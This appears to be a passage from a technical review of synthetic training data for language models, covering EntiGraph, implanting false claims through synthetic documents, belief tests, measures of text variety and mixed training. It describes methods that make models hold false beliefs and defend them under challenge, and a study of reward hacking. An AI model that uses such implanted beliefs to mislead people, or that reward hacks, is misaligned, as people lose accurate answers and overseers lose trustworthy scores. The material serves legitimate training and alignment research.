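If a model can draw a conclusion from text in its prompt but not from text it was trained on, a developer can have it draw the conclusion in advance and then train it on the result. This technique is called implication augmentation. The new text only states what the original already implied, but the model no longer has to derive the conclusion when a user asks.

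Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, they worked one sentence at a time. They showed a model how "trillips are taller than zax" implies "zax are shorter than trillips", then asked it to rephrase another sentence and draw inferences from it. In the second, they put the whole training set in the prompt, followed by one document, and asked the model to state every consequence it could find by linking that document with the others. For Wren, only the second method could connect the document about the enquiry desk with the one about loans.

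Finetuning on the enlarged dataset improved scores on both reversals and syllogisms, and in many tests it worked better than putting the original documents in the prompt. On the richest dataset, an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, the whole-dataset version generally did best, but the differences between methods weren't large. Questions about categories with only one training fact remained hard.

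The enlarged dataset also worked better when each sentence was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that if a rewording follows the original in the same document, the model can predict it from the text just above and so learns less from it. A developer who writes "Wren says so when it is unsure, so a date without a warning is probably one it was confident of" might therefore benefit from also including the second half in separate documents.

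These tests were all about facts. In a preliminary experiment closer to behaviour, the team taught a model an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. With eight training examples, the model did better when it identified the type of expression before answering. Putting the same remark after the answer didn't help, so the benefit may have come from written reasoning during the test rather than better learning. Remarks written by a language model also didn't help, although the team hadn't refined the prompt that produced them. The case for adding inferences is therefore much weaker for behaviour than for facts.

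### EntiGraph, step by step

Prompting a model for "every consequence" doesn't specify which connections to write about. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method for choosing them systematically.

1. A language model reads a source document and lists its important entities: people, places, objects and concepts.
2. A program goes through the list and selects pairs and triples of entities.
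3. For each selection, the language model reads the source document again and writes about how those entities are related in it.
4. The model being taught trains on all the resulting text, mixed with some ordinary web text so that it doesn't lose its general abilities.

Suppose a short document about Wren yields ten entities, including doubt, dates, the archive and opening hours. Ten entities make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and the source probably discusses only a few of these combinations. A text written about "doubt" and "the archive" might explain that Wren should suggest checking the parish records when it isn't sure of a date. A paraphrase of the document would mention this only if the original did.

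Yang and colleagues applied the method to 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo expanded them to 455 million tokens, 350 times the original length. The team trained the Llama 3 8B base model on this text for two passes and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books. The model could reason in writing before it chose an answer, so it may have made some of the inferences during the test.

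| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training on the books | 39.49% |
| Trained on the original books | Below 39.49% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text | 56.22% |
| No training, with relevant passages in the prompt | 60.35% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text, with relevant passages in the prompt | 62.60% |

Training on the original books made the model worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow collection may have damaged its general English, and that the books stated their facts in too few ways.

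The team also had GPT-4 Turbo rephrase the books repeatedly, using three different prompts. Accuracy rose much more slowly with added rephrased text than with added EntiGraph text. The team stopped rephrasing at 38 million tokens, so the two methods can't be compared at 455 million, but the gap was already clear at equal amounts of text.

GPT-4 Turbo is far stronger than Llama 3 8B, so the EntiGraph text might have passed on some of GPT-4 Turbo's general ability. To check this, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) repeated the test with 334 million tokens generated by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model much closer to the one being taught. Accuracy was lower throughout than with GPT-4 Turbo's text but rose at the same rate, and EntiGraph still beat rephrasing by the same generator. The advantage doesn't seem to come from wording that differs more from the source either. About 23 per cent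 of the two-token sequences in EntiGraph's text also appeared in the source, compared with 21 per cent for the rephrased text.

Generated relations can be wrong. The researchers checked 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph text by hand and judged 53 per cent subjective. The source supported 94 per cent of the rest. Subjective sentences are reasonable in commentary on a novel, but in a persona document they could attribute to Wren opinions that its developer never intended.

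### Why the gains slow down

EntiGraph raised accuracy roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of learning, in which a language model memorizes every link between entities that its training text states but never infers a new one.

In this simplified model, each round draws an ordered pair of entities at random. If a chain of one or more links in the source leads from the first entity to the second, the generated text links the first directly to every other entity in the chain. If there is no such chain, the round adds nothing.

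Suppose the source links the ten entities in a chain, from the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on. Of the 90 ordered pairs, the source states 9 links and implies another 36. The remaining 45 run backwards along the chain and have no route. The link from the first entity to the third appears whenever a round draws the first entity followed by the third or any later one, which covers 8 of the 90 pairs. The link from the first to the tenth appears only if the round draws exactly that pair. If k of the 90 pairs would supply a link, the chance that it is still missing after t rounds is

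(1 − k/90)ᵗ

On average, the first 45 rounds add about 26 of the 36 implied links. The next 45 add between five and six more, and the 45 after that add only about two, because by then most rounds repeat links already in the text.

Yang and colleagues derive the same pattern for large random networks of entities. They call it a mixture of exponentials:

Acc(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here Acc(t) is the share of all possible links that the model knows after t rounds, p is the share that the source states, and C is the share that deduction can add. The formula groups the missing links by how easy they are to reach. μ(k) is the proportion of them in group k, and aₖ is the chance that one round supplies a given link in that group. In the chain of ten, p is 9/90, C is 36/90 and aₖ is k/90. The curve rises quickly at first, then roughly logarithmically, and flattens once the text contains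 every link that follows from the source.

The formula closely fits EntiGraph's accuracy up to 455 million tokens. This fit is fairly weak evidence for the explanation, because a formula with this many adjustable parameters can fit most smooth curves, and the experiment ended before any plateau appeared. The assumption that models never infer a link is also too strong.

### Consequences that models work out unaided

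Models can sometimes infer a fact that no training document states. Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one task, they trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without any written reasoning. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could determine whether a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that linked them and compute its inverse. These inferences were unreliable, though, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

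The most important difference from the two-hop failures is probably that making the inference directly lowers the training loss. If the model represents the unnamed city as Paris, it can predict every distance better. By contrast, knowing that Wren can't renew loans doesn't help the model predict either the sentence about Wren or the sentence about the enquiry desk.

Existing knowledge also seems to matter. The model had already learned roughly where Paris is, so it only had to connect a new label with a familiar place. Lampinen and colleagues made their mathematical procedure unlike any real one so that a model couldn't rely on what it had already learned.

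Other facts can also indirectly support a reversed statement. Finetuning alone gave above-chance scores on reversed statements about the invented hierarchy, but not on those about isolated facts about celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on "birds include eagles" and also reads that eagles have wings. The second fact makes "eagles are a type of bird" more plausible, even if the model never reverses the first.

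These differences suggest which consequences Wren's developer can leave out. If many documents describe Wren's behavior in different situations, and a single trait explains all of it, the model has a good chance of inferring that trait. But the developer should write down that Wren was probably confident of a date it gave without a warning, because knowing this wouldn't make the original description easier to predict.

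## Varied documents compared with paraphrases of one text

A developer can't list every consequence of a claim in advance, but can generate thousands of documents that take the claim for granted in settings where different consequences come up. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on such documents and compared the result with training on the same number of paraphrases of a single text. This is the most direct test of whether varied documents teach a model anything that paraphrases don't.

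### From one account to 40,000 documents

The team trained a separate copy of a chat model on each of 24 false claims, using documents produced in several steps. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

1. The team begins with a "universe context", an account several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.
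2. A language model lists types of document that could support the account, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. For each type, the model proposes ideas for specific documents.
4. The model writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens.
5. The model criticizes and revises each document.

The account keeps the documents from contradicting one another. For instance, a single sentence saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't specify whether the Earth's year would be a different length, so different documents might give different answers.

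The team then trained the model on 40,000 documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, partly to stop it from bringing up the claim where it didn't belong. One round of revision strengthened the model's belief, but a second round made no difference or slightly weakened it.

For Wren, the account might describe how a library's staff came to rely on its warnings. The document types could include volunteer guides and letters of complaint, and one idea for a letter might be a genealogist complaining that Wren wouldn't commit to a baptism date.

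Later projects use similar methods. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) filters and resamples its lists of document types and ideas to keep them diverse. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* varies scenarios and framings while keeping the content consistent.

### Testing what the model believes

In these experiments, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues tested this in several ways, shown here for the claim about cakes.

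| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Open-ended question | Answer a question about baking temperatures |
| Multiple choice | Choose between the true and false temperatures |
| Comparison of accounts | Read full accounts of both versions and decide which is likelier to be true |
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe |
| Causal implication | Describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery |
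| Estimate | Work out a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment |
| Challenge | Keep to the claim after a warning about false training, when looking for errors in a text, or in a debate |

The estimate is several steps removed from the claim, because the budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. The practical tasks are most like asking Wren about the chapel bell, since the user wants something done and isn't asking about the claim. But Wren has to change how it replies, while the model only has to use a fact about ovens.

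The challenges help distinguish belief from compliance with an instruction. A model with the false claim in its prompt often used it in practical tasks and estimates, but frequently gave it up when challenged. Models trained on the documents mostly maintained the claim, even over four turns of debate with Claude 4 Sonnet. Giving a trained model more time to reason also made little difference.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a similar pattern with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. They trained one model on documents about thousands of claims, putting each claim in a tag in the prompt, so that the model would accept any new claim placed in the tag. This model used new claims in estimates nearly as often as models trained separately on each claim, but it was more likely to back down when a user objected.

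### The same number of documents with more variety

Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of the training text by changing the number of distinct prompts used to generate it, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. The most varied setting used 20,000 prompts, or one for every two documents. Another setting used ten prompts, each of which produced about 4,000 documents. The least varied setting used a single prompt to paraphrase the universe context, so the model trained on 40,000 versions of the same account.

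Greater variety had little effect on scores for the open-ended questions, the multiple-choice questions or the comparisons of accounts, but it greatly improved scores on the practical tasks, causal implications and estimates. The paper plots the averages without giving the numbers, so the direction of the result is clearer than its exact size.

Paraphrases were therefore enough to teach the model to answer questions about the claim. This fits the chatbot experiments, in which GPT-3 learned a usable description from rewordings after failing to learn one from identical copies. But 40,000 versions of one account all present the claim alongside the same few topics, so a model trained on them gets little practice in using the oven temperature when the subject is, for example, a maintenance budget.

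Slocum and colleagues' explanation for the result is that diverse documents "force broad integration into existing knowledge". The biography experiments suggest a more specific mechanism, that changing the text around the claim may keep the model from using that text as a shortcut, which it did for Anya's employer. This is a guess, because Slocum's team didn't examine how variety changed the model's internal states.

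Another, simpler explanation is that the varied documents added content. A safety manual for bakery staff might state what gloves they need to handle trays from a 450°F oven. A model trained on it could then answer a question about kitchen safety by recalling the manual instead of working out the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of document variety from that of implication augmentation. Researchers could test this by collecting every statement in the varied documents into one long account and training a model on paraphrases of it. If that model did as well on the estimates as the one trained on varied documents, the added content would explain the improvement.

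Other results suggest that both matter. The team also generated explanatory text that stated the claim directly, rather than within a news article or other specific kind of document. Documents worked better, even with the same number of tokens, so putting a claim in a realistic setting seems to help. However, *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that rewrites in different styles often covered very similar topics, and that adding more of them brought diminishing returns. Focusing each rewrite on a particular question produced more varied text. A developer who asks for a newsletter, a poem and a memo about Wren may therefore get three versions of the same point unless the prompts also specify different situations.

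The variety experiment didn't include any of the challenges, so it doesn't show whether paraphrases produce a belief that is as hard to argue away as one learned from varied documents, or a much weaker one.

### Consistency, directness and realism

Varied documents can still be bad training material. Slocum and colleagues started with a set of documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise separate copies of the set, each time focusing on one kind of fault. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more clearly each helped substantially, while making the documents more realistic helped much less.

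Varied documents still need to describe the behaviour clearly. A newsletter about a trip to the archive adds a new setting, but the model may learn little about candour if the newsletter only describes Wren as "careful as usual". It would be better to say that Wren admitted it didn't know the date.

Explicit warnings did surprisingly little to stop the model from learning the false claims. The team put a notice at the top of every document stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. The warnings reduced the model's belief in the most absurd claims but hardly changed its belief in the others. The model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but apparently didn't use this ability during training.

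Asking the model to pretend had a much larger effect. The team trained it on conversations whose system prompt contained the false account, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to act as though it were true. When they removed that prompt for testing, the model no longer expressed the belief. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective at preventing belief in documents than in conversations. If this carries over to character traits, Wren's developer should be wary of training conversations that begin with an instruction to pretend to be Wren, since the model might stop being candid when that instruction is removed.

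### When the source of a claim matters

Slocum and colleagues thought models might learn more from documents with credible sources. They revised the finished documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. None of these changes made a difference. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

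They were following up an experiment that had a different outcome. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) finetuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on questions about famous people whose names were replaced with random aliases. Separate "definitions" linked each alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags, a reliable one for definitions that always agreed with the answers in the training data and an unreliable one for those that never did.

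In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. It then answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. Better memorization of those definitions can't explain it, since the training loss was essentially the same for both tags.

A possible explanation is that the reliable tag changes how much a definition teaches the model about related questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this with the average similarity between gradients:

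A = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ cos(∇Dᵢ, ∇Qᵢⱼ)

∇Dᵢ is the gradient from the definition of alias i, and ∇Qᵢⱼ is the gradient from the j-th of k questions about that alias. The alignment A is averaged over n aliases. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that makes the definition easier to predict also tends to make the right answer more likely. A was higher for the reliable tag, even for aliases the model hadn't trained on yet. It isn't clear why ordinary training produces this alignment.

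The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags perfectly predicted reliability, and the training data included questions that showed this. The difference shrank when they made the tags less predictive, and it vanished when the tags carried no information. A university's name in ordinary web text is a much weaker predictor of whether a statement is true. Each alias also had only one definition, whereas Slocum and colleagues' model was trained on 40,000 documents that all supported the same claim, so a source's reputation may have had little further effect.

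A source's reputation may matter more when sources disagree, as the two invented news sources did in the GPT-3 experiment. A developer whose documents all agree about Wren probably gains little by attributing them to respected experts.

### Claims that contradict what the model knows

Belief also depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with. Slocum and colleagues divided their claims into four groups.

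| Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| False version of an earlier event | Kansas voters narrowly removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Training on obvious falsehoods produced the most fragile beliefs. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law also influenced its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when asked, the model could find the error in a text that stated this law.

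The team found a similar divide when it probed a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which it had trained on 20 false and 20 true claims. A probe designed to separate true from false statements identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Its success with the other false claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often and the probe seems to have partly detected how normal a statement sounded.

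The model's ratings of the claims' plausibility, on a scale of 1 to 10, predicted fairly weakly which ones training would implant. The log-probability that the untrained model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions was a better predictor, with r² values near 0.6 on most tests. Wren's developer could try something similar before generating any documents, by asking the untrained model to choose between a description of an assistant that admits doubt and one of an assistant that always sounds certain. A very low probability for the wanted description might be a sign that the trait needs more text, although no one has shown that this measure works for traits.

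### From false facts to character

It is safer to compare scores for different training texts on the same test than to compare scores across tests, because the tests handled vague answers differently. Claude 4 Sonnet judged which version of the facts each answer supported, and the team left out answers it found ambiguous. For practical tasks, it was told to call an answer ambiguous whenever in doubt. For causal implications, an answer that was consistent with the truth and didn't mention the false claim counted as belief in the truth. The same vague answer could therefore be left out of the practical-task score but lower the score for belief in the false claim on causal implications.

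This kind of training can also affect more than the chosen claim. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, while their scores on general capability tests stayed about the same. The experiment covered only false claims, so true descriptions of an assistant might not have this effect.

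The largest gap is between believing a fact and adopting a value. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested isolated facts, not larger systems of belief or views about what is right. *Shallow Beliefs* used the method for something closer to character. Its documents described a world in which people had come to see reward hacking (an AI system exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) as helpful for making AI safe. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways, but they didn't. A shortage of text is an unlikely reason, since the model trained on about 200 million tokens of these documents, ten times what Slocum and colleagues used for each claim.

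## Why model-written paraphrases vary less than they seem to

A set of documents can contain many tokens but little variety, because developers usually have a language model write the documents. Suppose Wren's developer asks a model 1,000 times to reword "Wren says so when it is unsure". The model samples each reply separately, but from the same probability distribution. If a few wordings have most of the probability, most of the 1,000 texts will be those wordings with small changes.

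### How preference training narrows a model's writing

Most assistants go through preference training, in which people rate or compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the narrowing to the raters, who tend to favour familiar text. They model the reward for reply y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

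Here r_true is the reply's actual quality, π_ref is the probability that the base model gives the reply, and ε is noise. The base model's probability stands in for how typical the reply is, so a positive α means that raters favor the more typical of two equally good replies.

Among 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had scored equally for correctness, the more typical reply still tended to get a higher score for helpfulness, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Some of the difference may be deserved, since clear writing is also easier to predict.

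Preference training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best model under that objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If two replies are equally good, the ratio of their probabilities is the base model's ratio raised to the power γ. With γ at 3, a wording that is ten times as likely as another under the base model becomes a thousand times as likely. This effect is especially strong in paraphrasing, because accurate rewordings of a sentence are nearly all equally good.

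Other training data can narrow the output too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Models are also poor at deliberately producing random output. In one test from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5 per cent of 200 runs.

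### Different models, similar text

Using several models may not add much variety, because they often write much the same thing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies from each model to each request. They compared the replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and usually close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

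When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Replies from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarities are less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of replies to different requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. But replies to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured same-request pairs with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32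 per cent of them were above 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

Counting ideas directly gives more convincing evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of them compared time to a river, against 90.2 per cent in the original study's data. Neither study compared the models with people, who have also long compared time to a river. But whether people would do better hardly matters to a developer who needs varied training text.

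The prompt also limits how much the paraphrases vary. A thousand replies to "write a library newsletter about Wren admitting doubt" will all be about a library, and probably about a successful enquiry, whichever model writes them.

### What 1,000 texts are worth

The simplest measure of variety, distinct-n, measures only wording, not content. It is the number of different n-word sequences in a collection divided by the total number. "Wren says so when it is unsure" and "If Wren isn't certain, it tells you" contain 12 two-word sequences with no repeats, so they get the maximum score of 1 despite meaning the same thing. "Wren says so when it is unsure of a date" and "Wren says so when it is unsure of a dose" score only 10/18, or 0.56, although the second introduces a new and more serious situation.

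Average embedding similarity, taken over every pair of texts, comes closer to measuring content. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different texts a collection is worth. For n texts, let K be the table of similarities between every pair, with 1s on the diagonal, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Suppose 1,000 texts form 20 clusters of 50 identical texts, and texts in different clusters have nothing in common. Then K/n has 20 eigenvalues of 1/20 and the rest are 0, so V = exp(log 20) = 20. The table compares this with other invented collections of 1,000 texts.

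| Collection | Average similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All different, with similarity 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 20 equal clusters, with similarity 1 inside and 0 between | 0.05 | 20 |
| One cluster of 810 and 19 clusters of 10, with the same similarities | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| 20 equal clusters, with similarity 0.99 inside and 0.7 between | 0.71 | 4.6 |
| All different, with similarity 0.7 | 0.70 | 15 |

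Average similarity is nearly the same for the first two collections, because each text in a cluster of 50 matches only 49 of the other 999 texts. It is also similar for the last three collections, even though they are very different from one another.

The Vendi score handles clusters much better, but it depends on how similar the clusters are to each other. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7 if they answer the same request. At that similarity, 20 clusters count as fewer than 5 texts, and 1,000 different ideas count as only 15. The score is therefore useful for comparing two collections that answer similar requests, if both are measured with the same embedding model, but it isn't a literal count of ideas.

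It can also rise without new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues used a close relative of the Vendi score called effective rank, which works from the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance. When they asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the effective rank of all the models' replies together rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, based on labels that a language model gave each reply, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. (The labeller couldn't classify many of the poetic replies, so it may have missed some new ideas.)

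Wren's developer could also have a model label the setting, the user's problem and the outcome of each document. If pₖ is the share of documents with label k, the effective number of labels is exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ). The largest share matters too, because a hundred document types are of little use if 80 per cent of the documents are newsletters. One weakness of labels is that the count depends on whether the labeller treats a wrong date and a wrong year as one problem or two.

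### Habits that run through every document

Texts can differ in topic, wording and setting and still share a pattern that these measures miss. A team at Google DeepMind found this while training Gemini 3 Flash on model-written text about good traits. To teach the model when to take initiative, they generated conversations in which it asked users to clarify vague requests. Each conversation was reasonable by itself, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

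According to the team, if too much of the data has the form "if X, then Y", a model can reduce its loss by learning "always do Y". Every conversation contained a vague request, so the model didn't have to check for one. This resembles the shortcut in the biography experiments. Wren's developer could make the same mistake by generating only documents in which Wren is unsure. The collection also needs cases in which Wren knows the answer and simply gives it.

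The team built a three-step procedure to find such habits before training.

1. **Scan.** A language model reads several batches of examples and lists recurring structures, phrases and behaviours in each.
2. **Cluster.** The procedure merges similar items and keeps only those that appeared in more than one scan.
3. **Autorate.** A language model checks a larger sample for each remaining pattern, and the procedure counts the clear matches and the looser ones.

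The procedure revealed a recurring story in the documents, in which a character criticizes Gemini for something it did, then suddenly realizes that Gemini was right. The team thinks this sent a muddled signal, presumably because much of the text argues against the behaviour it is meant to teach. They added the story to a list of patterns for the generator to avoid, along with "propaganda", their name for corporate-sounding praise with little to back it up.

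Two habits each appeared in more than 20 per cent of the conversations: opening with sympathy for the user's feelings, and opening with a verdict on the user's premise. For each habit, the team removed the conversations that contained it and retrained the model. Verdicts fell from 52 to 41 per cent of the model's openings, and sympathy fell from 26 to 20 per cent.

The reductions were fairly small, perhaps because the filter missed some examples or Gemini picked up the habits elsewhere in its training. Removing the sympathetic openings did not change the model's score on the test for endorsing users' delusions, although the team had suspected that these openings made it more willing to do so. A shared pattern can therefore change how a model writes without affecting the behaviour a developer is measuring, which makes the pattern easy to overlook.

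Word choice can also teach a model something unintended. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the surprised tone of their synthetic documents helped their probe pick out the false claims. The probe correctly classified true claims that the team had also implanted with synthetic documents, so a general machine-written style can't be the full explanation. If many newsletters report with surprise that Wren "actually admitted" it didn't know, a model might learn that candour is unusual for an assistant.

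Training on documents that all share a subject affects a model even when it reads unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on narrow material, including synthetic documents about false claims, and found that their internal states differed consistently on the first few words of unrelated web text. Adding this difference to the trained model's internal states as it wrote made its output resemble the training documents. With the difference added, a model trained on false claims about baking wrote about cake even when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the effect but sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well.

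### Which remedies are worth paying for

The easiest remedy is to ask for several texts in one request. The model can then avoid repeating the versions it has already written, which it can't do across 1,000 separate requests because none of them includes the others' outputs. *Verbalized Sampling* also asks the model to give a probability with each text. The idea is that a model's most typical answer to a request for one joke is a well-known joke, but asking for a distribution makes a range of jokes the most typical answer.

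The variety scores below are 100 × (1 − average similarity), averaged over several models. For the last column, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition maths questions using each method, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights was trained on them and then given three maths tests.

| Request | Variety of poems | Variety of jokes | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 11.4 | 30.0 | 34.5% |
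| Five texts | 18.3 | 58.8 | 42.1% |
| Five texts with probabilities | 21.9 | 62.5 | 45.5% |

The Qwen3 model scored 40.7 per cent without this training, so training on questions written one at a time made it worse. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the better results to greater variety, although the questions may also have differed in quality. Most of the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities worked about as well as asking only for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. Wren's developer should ask for short lists, because quality falls when a model has to write too many texts in one reply, and can treat the probabilities as optional.

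Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common, is also almost free. If p is a token's original probability, a temperature of T changes it to

p_T ∝ p^(1/T)

In theory, a higher temperature counteracts the sharpening from preference training, but it also raises the chance of nonsense. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a sampling method that excludes very unlikely tokens. This produced fewer near-identical replies, but 61.2 per cent of pairs of replies still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling, so Jiang and colleagues' result is weak evidence against other sampling methods. Still, a higher temperature is unlikely to change the setting of the Wren example from the library to a pharmacy.

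Varied seeds can make a model's paraphrases differ more, because each request starts from different material. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) uses random strings as seeds, which can push a model towards different choices but contain no information about the world. A list of real situations is probably more useful for training documents. EntiGraph's pairs of entities worked as seeds of this kind, and they produced more useful text than repeated rephrasing did. The main drawback is the effort of making the list, and if a model writes it, the developer needs to check that its items vary too.

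Staged generation is a systematic way to make seeds. A model plans document types and specific ideas before it writes anything. The Google DeepMind team also planned which trait each document would show, how the trait would appear, and why the action was an example of it. They list this planning among the differences between their successful and unsuccessful datasets, but they didn't test it separately. It adds a few model calls per document, which take little compute compared with training on a bad collection.

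The evidence for using several generator models is mixed. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may add little real diversity, and the count of river metaphors supports this. But each model also has some distinct habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that Gemma tends to use the name Elara, while other models tend to use Elias. Mixing models would at least make each such habit less common in the paraphrases, although it means paying for several models and checking the output of each.

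Deduplication removes texts whose embeddings are too similar. It takes very little compute per document but shrinks the collection. If 1,000 texts form 20 tight clusters, strict deduplication leaves about 20, and the developer has to generate more. A similarity threshold of 0.8 would remove many texts with different ideas, so it would be sensible to read some of the pairs near the threshold before deleting anything. Deduplication also can't remove a habit shared by texts on different subjects.

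Rewriting can remove such habits, but it costs the most because a strong model has to criticize each document and often rewrite it from scratch. The Google DeepMind team recommends that developers on a budget save their most expensive model for this stage. In their experience, a strong model that critiques and fully rewrites a bad draft can do better than the same model writing in one attempt. They suggest that problems may be easier to see once the text exists. But a single rewriter could also add phrases it overuses to every document, so the developer should scan the rewritten text again.

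## Mixing and ordering descriptions with questions and examples

Besides documents about Wren, its developer will also train on questions with answers and example conversations, which usually come after the documents. This order may matter, because experiments on facts suggest that a model stores a fact differently if it has already seen the kind of question the fact answers.

### Questions about half the people

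Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model first on one biography per person, then on questions about half the people. It correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the other half. Mixed training, which combined the biographies and the same questions from the start, raised this to 86.6 per cent, although the model still saw no questions about the other half. Mixed training on more natural biographies written by LLaMA gave 77.7 per cent.

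Extra exposure to the biographies can't explain the improvement. Both models had 80,000 steps of pretraining, but in mixed training only a fifth of the tokens came from biographies, so the model saw each biography about 108 times instead of 540.

Allen-Zhu and Li tracked what the model learned about each half of the people, and its progress followed an odd order:

1. It answered questions about the people in the practice half.
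2. It predicted the facts in those people's biographies.
3. Much later, it predicted the facts in the other half's biographies.
4. It answered questions about the other half.

The model apparently learned the first group's facts from the questions and only then connected them with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to "studying to pass the test", in which a student starts with past exam questions and looks up the answers in the textbook. They consider this way of learning abnormal, but it works. A likely reason is that the questions, like shuffled biographies, keep the model from relying on other details, such as Anya's date of birth, to recall a fact. Once the model has learned to recall facts directly from the names of 50,000 people, it can store the other half's facts in the same way.

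The questions made up 80 per cent of the training tokens. A higher share gave better results, especially when the biographies had little variety. Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2 per cent of LLaMA's training tokens came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A handful of questions about Wren probably wouldn't have a similar effect.

### Matching the question to the stored fact

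Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on three pretrained models. Mixed training beat training on biographies first and questions afterwards by more than 38 percentage points. The models learned the biographies and the practice questions almost equally well under both methods, so the difference was in how well they could retrieve what they had learned.

To find out why, the team compared a model's internal state while it read a biography, h_bio, with its state while it read a question about the same fact, h_qa. They trained one probe on the practice questions and applied it to both states for the other people. The share of stored facts that the model failed to retrieve from the question is

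F = (Acc(h_bio) − Acc(h_qa)) / Acc(h_bio)

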